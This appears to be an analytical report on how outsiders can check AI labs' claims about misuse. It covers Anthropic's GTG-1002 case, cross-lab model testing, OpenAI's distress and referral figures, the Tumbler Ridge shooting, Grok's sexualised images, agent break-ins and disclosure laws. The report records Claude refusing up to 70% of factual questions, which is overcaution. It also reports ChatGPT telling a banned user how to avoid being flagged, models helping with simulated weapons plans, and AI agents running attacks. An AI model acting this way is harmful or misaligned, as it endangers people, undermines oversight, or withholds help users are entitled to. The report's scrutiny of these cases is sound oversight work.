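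Labs have some good reasons to withhold indicators. Attackers can change network addresses quickly, and a detailed list might reveal how the lab found them. Because this group relied heavily on widely available tools, file signatures might also have matched many unrelated hackers. But a timeline, some of the attackers' addresses and a few redacted prompts would have given outsiders something to test. Sharing evidence privately with the authorities may protect victims as well as publishing it would, but it doesn't let readers check whether Anthropic overstated the case.

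Anthropic does not appear to have published the missing indicators in response to the complaint. Logan Graham, who led its team for testing dangerous capabilities, testified to a US House committee that December, but testimony cannot replace technical evidence. The company's practice has since improved, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups, such as network addresses and the places where attackers stored stolen data.

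The table shows how much outside support the main claims about GTG-1002 have gained.

| Anthropic's claim | Support since November 2025 |
|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | No published evidence lets outsiders repeat the attribution; Anthropic now writes of a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign |
| The group broke into a few of about thirty targets | Anthropic named no victims, and none seems to have confirmed an attack publicly |
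| AI did 80–90% of the work | The figure still rests on Anthropic's own records and method of counting |
| AI agents can carry out most stages of an attack | Google has described similar systems from its own evidence |

Google's evidence on the last claim has grown stronger. In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, Help Net Security reported. That was consistent with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, in which people chose targets and made key decisions. Two months later, the latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its title that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". According to Hindustan Times, it describes software that found and exploited weaknesses without a person directing it and was linked to attacks on French websites. This evidence makes the method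 Anthropic described in 2025 more believable, but doesn't confirm that GTG-1002 used it or how well it worked.

Another of Anthropic's cases has much better support. Its September report describes a Russian espionage group that took over hotel WiFi systems and redirected guests to malicious software. Microsoft had already published a report on that method in July. The two companies presumably saw different parts of the operation, so their overlapping accounts are better evidence than either would be alone. Anthropic knew about Microsoft's findings when it wrote its report, which makes the agreement slightly weaker evidence.

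### Outside evaluators don't see customers

The outside evaluators could not have settled the argument over GTG-1002, because they test models and safeguards and don't investigate what customers did. To check a misuse investigation, an evaluator would need the customers' conversations and the records that link their accounts. Reuters reports that even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data.

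Boero reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is access to customer data. Bank examiners can read a sample of loan files to check how the bank judged its borrowers, but METR can't review a sample of banned accounts to check Anthropic's decisions about its users.

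Privacy helps justify this restriction even though the people who used Claude in attacks may have a weak claim to it, because their conversations can contain other people's private information. ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from one company, and the Russian group copied whole mailboxes. An evaluator who read the full records might see this stolen data.

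A lab could avoid most of the problem with a narrower review, in which a vetted reviewer examines a random sample of closed cases on the lab's own computers, with victims' details removed. The reviewer could check whether the evidence supported the published account, whether the lab had warned victims, and how long it had taken to act. The sample would have to include cases the lab had decided not to publish, or the reviewer would see only those that reflect best on the lab.

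### What Clio can show

Anthropic has a tool called Clio that studies conversations without showing them to people. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described it in a 2024 paper, *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. The person using Clio sees a map of topics and how common they are.

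The researchers ran Clio on a million Claude conversations and found that more than 10% were about building websites and apps. They also tested it on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. It also helped the company discover that its classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked Claude to translate it. An outsider with regular access to such results could learn whether a type of fraud was growing, or whether Anthropic's filters were missing a common problem.

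But the rule that protects privacy also removes rare cases. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a million would contain about ten. If those ten concerned different subjects, none would form a group large enough to appear. An outsider might see a large group labelled "biology homework" without knowing that it included a dangerous conversation with someone who was not a student.

Clio's summaries can't prove what someone intended either, and an outsider can't go back to the conversation to see whether Claude summarised it fairly. Anthropic decides which conversations to include, how small a group can be and which results to release. For its own safety investigations, it restricts some results to authorised staff, who can follow up on suspicious activity. Clio therefore lets outsiders study patterns of use, but not check whether Anthropic was right about GTG-1002.

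### Testing the public product

Researchers who can't see a lab's records can still buy an account and try to misuse the product themselves. This tests the version ordinary customers get, and the lab doesn't have to approve the questions. But testing whether a chatbot will help write a phishing email looks much like trying to write one, so the researcher may lose the account.

Midjourney banned the film concept artist Reid Southen while he and the AI critic Gary Marcus were testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes and characters from well-known films.

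*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) proposed that companies protect people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one from account suspension. To stop companies favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualified. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

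The technical promise matters because a lab can close a researcher's account in seconds, even if it never sues. Some labs already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to read another customer's data, but those policies often did not cover research into bias, dangerous advice or copied images.

In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from that law. An exemption would therefore have done little to prevent account bans.

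In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and a larger group, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, broader reporting programmes with legal protection, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. The central body would help when the same trick works on several models. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt. Like the earlier proposals, it depends on companies choosing to adopt it.

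Labs have reason to worry that criminals would abuse a promise to protect anyone who claims to be a researcher. The GTG-1002 operators said they were doing security tests. One attacker in Anthropic's September report broke into two companies and demanded money from them, then claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

Registering researchers in advance would deal with much of this, and the lab could still suspend an account if a test threatened real people. But even with perfect protection, researchers would learn only what the product lets them do. They might show that a chatbot writes convincing scam messages in 40 of 50 attempts, but they couldn't tell how many scammers had used it.

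### When labs test each other

Rival labs have the skill to test each other's models and little reason to be lenient. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

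Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks, design biological weapons and make drugs. It also judged that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude was more prone to some kinds of jailbreak than OpenAI's own models. In tests of whether models make things up, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions, which avoided false statements but made it much less useful.

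A lab is more believable when it publishes a comparison that makes its own product look bad than when it finds fault only with its competitor. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the exercise and could decline another. Both stressed that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with external tools.

In a similar exchange for misuse, each lab might give the other the indicators from ten closed cases and ask whether it had seen the same attackers on its platform. It probably would have seen some, since attackers often use several models. This would test a lab's findings against records it doesn't control. Unlike the original exercise, though, it would involve customers, who might reasonably object to competitors sharing information about them.

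### Twenty million conversations

Outsiders have obtained a large set of real ChatGPT conversations through a lawsuit unrelated to misuse. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work and whether people used it as a substitute for reading the news. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing information that identified the users.

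OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations when the publishers asked for more, but it objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that a complete conversation reveals much more about someone than a single answer. It offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The Times replied that users' privacy was not at risk, because OpenAI would remove identifying details and a court order would restrict who could see the rest.

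Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider in December, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The courts accepted that users had a real privacy interest, but considered it adequately protected by the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and the limits on access. Conversations that contained no newspaper text could also matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein found that the law did not require Wang to choose the least intrusive method for users.

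OpenAI had a point that removing names doesn't always hide who a user is. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with the local headteacher may be easy to recognise. The users also had no say in the matter, and most had probably never thought a newspaper's lawyers might read their chats. The court order reduces the danger by restricting who can read the chats, but it can't make those with such identifying details anonymous.

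Researchers could use a random sample of this size to estimate how common misuse is. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15%, provided that researchers could recognise them. They could also run the lab's classifiers on the sample and count the harmful conversations the classifiers missed. No lab has published a comparable check by outsiders on customers' conversations.

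The publishers can't do this themselves, because the order lets them use the material only for their lawsuit. The sample also ends in November 2024, before the AI-run attacks that Anthropic and Google now describe. Because the users' identities have been removed, nobody could follow one person across several accounts, as investigators did with GTG-1002. A reviewer would need those links to check a particular investigation, though not to study how common misuse is.

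## Does public pressure make labs disclose more?

A judge could order OpenAI to hand over conversations in the newspapers' lawsuit. Most outsiders have no such power, so they learn about harmful use when a lab decides to publish something. Labs often do this soon after a lawsuit, a violent crime or bad headlines, but that timing is weak evidence that criticism prompted them to publish. The big labs publish safety material all the time, and someone is nearly always criticising them, so almost any disclosure will come soon after a complaint.

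There is a good case that pressure caused a particular disclosure if most of these things are true:

- The lab published soon after the pressure began, and had not already planned to.
- It gave the pressure as a reason, or was answering a specific demand. Companies like to present their disclosures as voluntary, so an admission is stronger evidence than silence.
- Companies that faced less criticism did not publish the same thing at about the same time. If they did, a shared cause such as a new law might explain it.
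- The lab kept publishing after the attention faded. A lab that stops may still have reacted to pressure, but outsiders get only a single snapshot.

A lab can also respond to pressure by changing its product. That may protect people, but it doesn't tell outsiders how much harm had already happened.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In a post that month, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced a 120-day programme of improvements. The programme included sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI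 to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) on 27 October, 55 days into that programme. The post estimated how many users were in distress but gave only percentages, so the numbers of people in this table assume 800 million weekly users, the total Sam Altman had given.

| What the user showed | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
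|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several of these signs, so the three groups don't add up to nearly 3 million people.

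To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then used its systems to search for matching conversations. It called the results an initial analysis that might "change materially", and acknowledged in a footnote that it had to trade false alarms against missed cases.

False alarms alone could make the estimate much too high. Suppose only 0.05% of users showed suicidal intent, and the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would report the same 0.15%, but two-thirds of the 1.2 million people would be false alarms. The true figure could also be higher than 0.15% if the system missed many people who hinted at their plans. OpenAI did not publish the error rates readers would need to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

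The post began with OpenAI's estimate that its latest update had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards across the three areas. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared answers also preferred the new model to the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

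These are real improvements if OpenAI measured them correctly, but they don't show how often ChatGPT answers badly in ordinary use. A 65% reduction could take that rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. ChatGPT still failed in 9% of the test conversations, but OpenAI chose those because they were hard, so that figure isn't the ordinary rate. If ChatGPT failed even 1% of the 1.2 million people who showed suicidal intent each week, that would be 12,000 people.

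The timing fits the idea that the lawsuit prompted the disclosure. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) also connects the two, noting that OpenAI faced growing legal scrutiny. But OpenAI's post did not mention the lawsuit. The company said it was sharing how it had made its improvements and how well they worked. It had already done some research on emotional reliance.

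Other companies' actions provide mixed evidence. Anthropic had published a study that June which put emotional conversations at 2.9% of all conversations with Claude, though it faced no lawsuit of this kind. So a lab may study this subject simply because it is important. But none of OpenAI's main rivals appears to have responded to the October post with its own estimate of how many users were suicidal, which makes an industry-wide change a less likely explanation.

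OpenAI has kept up only part of the disclosure. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for its new models, so readers can see how later models do on those tests. It does not appear to have updated its estimates of how many people are affected. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users. If the percentages in those estimates have stayed the same, about 1.8 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT may have raised or lowered those percentages, and outsiders have no way to tell.

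The lawsuit probably helped to bring these figures out when it did. It did not turn them into a regular series.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. The attacker killed two relatives at home, and five students and an educator at the secondary school, then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated system had flagged descriptions of gun violence and passed them to human reviewers. OpenAI did not call the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to do so, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

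OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It decided that the account showed no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI's later changes to its criteria suggest that reviewers had looked for a user who discussed a target, a method and a time. Someone who wrote about shootings for days without naming a school or a date would lose the account for breaking the usage policy, but might not be reported to police.

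The facts came out over more than eight months.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | OpenAI had banned the account and considered calling the police | The Wall Street Journal's report, which OpenAI confirmed |
| 26 February | The attacker had a second account | OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government |
| 28 April | How OpenAI reviews threats of violence | A post by OpenAI |
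| 24 September | Much of what the two accounts contained | An article in Mother Jones |
| 30 October | OpenAI had referred more than 200 cases to police in three months | A post by OpenAI |

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, so investigators did not have to rely on the newspapers. The public did.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned senior OpenAI leaders to Ottawa on 24 February to explain how they decided which cases to report. Ministers asked for a direct line between the company and Canadian police and concrete changes to its procedures. They left disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI had not shown the government the conversations.

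Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter with the company's commitments. OpenAI would set up the direct contacts, refer users in distress to local help, and improve its existing system for spotting banned users who return. The company had discovered the attacker's second account only after the name became public. It also promised to work with Canada on its criteria for referrals and on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

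The letter also shows that OpenAI had begun loosening the threshold before Canada complained. "Several months ago", O'Leary wrote, the company had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing to refine the criteria. Reviewers could now refer someone even if the person had not discussed a target, method and time, and OpenAI said it would refer the banned account if it were discovered today. By this account, the Canadian ministers got OpenAI to explain a change it had mostly already made. The contacts with Canadian police were new, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was adding them at the ministers' request.

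Solomon told BetaKit that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the commitments. He said Canadians deserved to know how reviewers made decisions, when they escalated a case and how they weighed privacy.

Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that Altman apologised to the town in late April for not alerting the police. A few days later, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which answers some of Solomon's questions. It explains that trained staff review flagged conversations in context and can ban the user, dismiss the flag or pass the case on. A small share of cases then gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health experts help with the difficult ones. But OpenAI gave no numbers, so readers could not tell even roughly how many people it referred each year.

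The first figure for how many cases OpenAI refers came from a leak. The company typically referred about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff reviewed about ten cases to settle on criteria. Investigators wanted to contact police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

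On 30 October, OpenAI published its own figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is at least 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the rate in the leak. User growth cannot explain the difference, since weekly users rose by only about half between October 2025 and September 2026. But the two figures may count different things, and OpenAI did not say how many of the referrals involved children, which countries they came from or how many turned out to be serious.

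OpenAI published a count of referrals after O'Leary promised the Canadian government more transparency about them. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that pressure led a lab to disclose more. In February, the government had not yet questioned Google, Meta or Anthropic about their rules, and none of them appears to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI also announced a Community Safety Report, which could include regular updates to the count.

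OpenAI could easily publish regular counts of the cases it refers to police by adding a row to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page already gives half-yearly totals for other contacts with the authorities. In the first half of 2026, for example, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests, up from 75 and 10 in the previous half-year. Readers can follow these numbers because OpenAI defines the categories and publishes the totals on a schedule.

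### What OpenAI still won't say

The attacker's ChatGPT conversations came to light through Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of them, and not through the public pressure. His most damaging finding was that ChatGPT had told the attacker, on the second account, how to avoid being flagged again. Follman told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that OpenAI had declined to answer any of the detailed questions he sent in several rounds over months. He still doesn't know whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account.

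If OpenAI's filters flagged the conversations, the company had another chance to act. Otherwise, the filters missed someone OpenAI had already banned for the same kind of writing. OpenAI could say which happened without publishing any of the conversations.

The lawsuits may help explain OpenAI's silence. Victims' families have filed seven, and British Columbia sued the company in California in September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI failed to warn police and never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. A company facing such claims has a strong reason to say nothing its opponents could use. A lawsuit can therefore make a company disclose less to the public while the case is under way, even if the court later forces the company to hand over much more.

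Government investigations can have a similar effect. When a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026, the company's public statement described its protections for children, according to Fortune (2026). The Associated Press asked a dozen of the attorneys general for details and had received no replies when the story appeared. OpenAI may well have given them information that the public has not seen.

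### Would more referrals help?

OpenAI said in February that reporting too many users would also cause harm. It gave the example, reported in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), of a young person and their family being distressed when police arrive unannounced.

This is a serious objection, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it at the time. If one in four of the 200 referrals concerned a real threat, police would have approached about 150 people who were writing fiction, playing a game or venting anger. Some of those visits would have ended after a short conversation, but others could have ended very badly, particularly if the person was already in a mental health crisis. The risk of a police visit would also give people another reason not to ask a chatbot for help.

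Pressure on this subject has come from both directions. According to Futurism, many people were furious in 2025 when they realised that OpenAI reported some conversations to the police. Some compared it to the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. They also pointed out that Altman had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. The comparison with therapists doesn't fully support his call for privacy, though, because in many places therapists may or must warn others if a patient seriously threatens someone.

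One case from the 2025 meeting shows how hard it can be to decide whether to call the police. A teenager in Texas had spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school, and had uploaded a photo of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. The decision may have spared his family a needless visit, but the lack of known violence doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. Most parents at that school would surely have wanted someone to check.

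It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack in Tumbler Ridge. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have given them enough reason to act, or it might have been filed with the earlier concerns and changed nothing. OpenAI had an opportunity to try to prevent the shooting, but British Columbia's premier, David Eby, went further and said it had had the opportunity to prevent it.

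More disclosure would help people weigh these harms. OpenAI could publish how many referrals police considered credible, how many involved children, and how many serious cases its reviewers decided not to refer. None of those totals would identify anyone. Without them, people can't tell whether the rise to 200 referrals a quarter means that OpenAI now catches many more dangerous people or mainly that it sends police to many more harmless ones.

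### The images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. The figure for children therefore rests on about 100 images, so its margin of error is roughly 20%, not counting any mistakes in judging age. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

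Regulators reacted quickly. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and later opened a formal investigation. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened one on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another two days later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

xAI answered with restrictions. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. In the middle of the month X said it had blocked Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of children made by Grok, which is a narrower claim than saying there were no sexualised ones.

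Neither company appears to have published its own count of the images, the people they showed, or the users who lost their accounts after requesting them. The pressure on xAI was more intense than anything OpenAI faced in October 2025. It led xAI to change the product within about two weeks, but not to publish any figures.

Outsiders could produce their own estimates only because Grok had posted the images publicly. Nobody outside xAI could do the same for images people made privately in Grok's app, just as nobody outside OpenAI can count suicidal users. xAI may have disclosed so little partly because publishing its own number for the public images would confirm its critics' estimates and invite questions about the private ones. Musk's companies may also care less about criticism from journalists and regulators, in which case public pressure works best on companies already fairly willing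 to respond to it.

### When labs disclosed their agents' incidents

Several labs had trouble with AI agents within a few months of each other in 2026, so we can compare how each incident became public.

Hugging Face had announced the July attack and called the FBI before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. By contrast, nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of anything when it disclosed its first three break-ins, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

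Anthropic's disclosure is hard to classify because it came soon after the pressure began, but the pressure was on a competitor. Anthropic may have feared that one of the victims would speak first, or its staff may have realised from OpenAI's experience that they should check. Either way, comparing a criticised company with a less criticised one can underestimate the effect of pressure, because the second may be reacting to what happened to the first.

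On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said it was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This followed two months of scrutiny and came four days after Altman promised to host embedded evaluators. The internal process may matter more than the six cases, because a company can't disclose incidents that its staff never recorded.

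Google confirmed an incident only after a newspaper had reported it. OpenAI, despite its other disclosures, delayed telling Australia about an incident involving files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A lab that tells the public about some incidents may still be slow to warn the people affected by another. Those people need the warning most because they may have to change passwords, notify patients or look for further damage, and a public report weeks later doesn't make up for the delay.

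Across these incidents, whether outsiders knew what had happened seems to have affected disclosure more than general criticism did. A lab has little to gain from silence once a victim or reporter knows, but much more when only its own staff do, as was the case for most of what the agents did during testing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

If public pressure generally made labs more open, measurements of the whole industry should show it. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users.

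Its early results suggested that public scoring led companies to disclose more. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 indicators each. This is fairly direct evidence that pressure can produce disclosure, since the companies were responding to the researchers' request.

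In the 2025 edition, published that December, the average fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators, raised their standards and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that the same firms published a third less than before. But it suggests that two years of rising public concern had not made the industry steadily more open. Companies were particularly secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release and with what effects. Outsiders would need the information about use and effects to judge misuse.

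The researchers suggest that the largest labs scored in the middle because a very low score would hurt their reputations, but being the most open would gain them little. If that is right, public criticism can get the worst performers to improve if they care about their image, but it won't do much to move a company from average to good.

The 2025 edition came out before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Grok images and the summer's agent incidents, so it can't measure any response to them. A score also gives very different disclosures equal weight. A lab could gain a point for describing its usage policy and lose one for withholding a count of serious incidents, though many readers would care far more about the incident count.

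### Flattering figures and the cost of candour

A company under pressure still chooses what to publish, and will tend to choose numbers that make it look good. OpenAI's October 2025 post gave the improvement in ChatGPT's answers but not the rate of bad ones. OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals looks reassuring to people who think it should have called the police in 2025, but it leaves out the mistakes that would worry people who fear surveillance. OpenAI also said that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it came up today, but nobody could check that decision, and almost nobody outside the company had seen the conversations.

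Partial figures can still be useful. Before October 2025, nobody outside OpenAI had a good idea whether thousands or millions of people talked to ChatGPT about suicide. But a figure that a company picks to answer its critics is likely to be least informative about what they criticize most. The best response is usually to ask for the figure needed to interpret it, such as the starting rate behind a percentage improvement or the share of referrals that turned out to be wrong.

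Companies that disclose problems also risk being punished for it. After OpenAI published its distress figures, Platformer ran an article headlined *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which tied the crisis to OpenAI's data. The article was a fair response to alarming numbers, but no rival got a similar headline, because no rival had published such numbers. Anthropic had a similar experience when it admitted that its biological filters had been off for eleven months on some platforms. A competitor with the same fault and a less informative risk report would have attracted no attention.

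An executive who sees this may reasonably decide to say less next time. METR had a related worry after the Hugging Face investigation, that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in. It is hard to know how often companies respond this way, because a disclosure that a company quietly drops leaves no trace. This may be why OpenAI failed to update its distress figures, but there could be other reasons, such as a change of method or staff.

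Journalists and officials still need to press candid companies to do better, because the harms they reveal are real, but they could put the same question to every company. After October 2025, for example, they could have asked Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI what share of their users showed signs of suicidal intent, and named the ones that refused to answer. Canada's government had the chance to do something similar when it said it would question the other chatbot companies about when they call the police. If it publishes their answers side by side, refusing to answer will hurt a company's reputation more than giving an unflattering answer.

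## What must labs show or report by law?

Public pressure works only on companies that care about it, but a law can require every large lab to disclose the same things and fine those that refuse. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, and each gives access to something different: the model, the company's safety procedures, serious incidents, or data on how people use the product. The table covers these laws and three arrangements with no penalties of their own.

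| Rule and date | Who gets in | What they may see | Who receives the findings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent evaluators appointed by the lab, with two exemptions | "Appropriate" access and information | The lab, then the Commission through the lab's report | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to the underlying duties |
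| EU Digital Services Act: researcher access from October 2025 | Researchers whom a national regulator has approved | Data held by designated large platforms and search engines | The researchers, who must publish their results | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Nobody | Published safety plans and model reports; confidential incident reports | The public and the state's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
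| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Nobody | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor | No binding minimum | No binding rule | None |
| Federal incident-reporting demand, October 2026 | Nobody | Security incidents | The federal government | None stated |

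### Access to the model

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require outside testing, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, does. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

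Labs that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the labs' own tests. A lab can skip the independent testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, which mainly helps with minor updates. A lab is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A lab that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

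The exemption for labs that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one could become a loophole, because the lab sets the terms it offers evaluators. If every evaluator declined to give a formal assessment on a short deadline, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, a lab could say it had searched and found none.

The Code also doesn't define "appropriate" access. It gives examples, such as access to a model's activations or to a version with few safeguards, but doesn't say which kind of access is appropriate for which models. Charnock and colleagues proposed their Access Levels partly to fill this gap, but no lab has to use them. A lab that lets evaluators only ask questions can therefore argue that this was appropriate for the model, and the Code gives the evaluators no way to appeal.

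The Code's terms for outsiders are more generous after a model's release. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to sue them or close their accounts for testing in good faith. A lab can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These commitments come close to the safe harbour that researchers have wanted since 2024, though each lab still sets the criteria for who gets access.

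Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a lab that refuses access or gives misleading answers. It can also order a lab to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can test a model only if the lab's documents leave it unclear whether the lab complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. But the lab doesn't choose the questions or the experts, which makes this the strongest power over models in the table.

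The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public could learn less from its tests than from a METR report. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a research model that stays inside the company, like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Safety procedures and audits

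California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. SB 53 doesn't require a lab to use outside evaluators, so a lab could meet this requirement by reporting that it used none.

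A lab can redact trade secrets and security details from these documents. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These terms are more open than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, but no official approves the redactions before publication.

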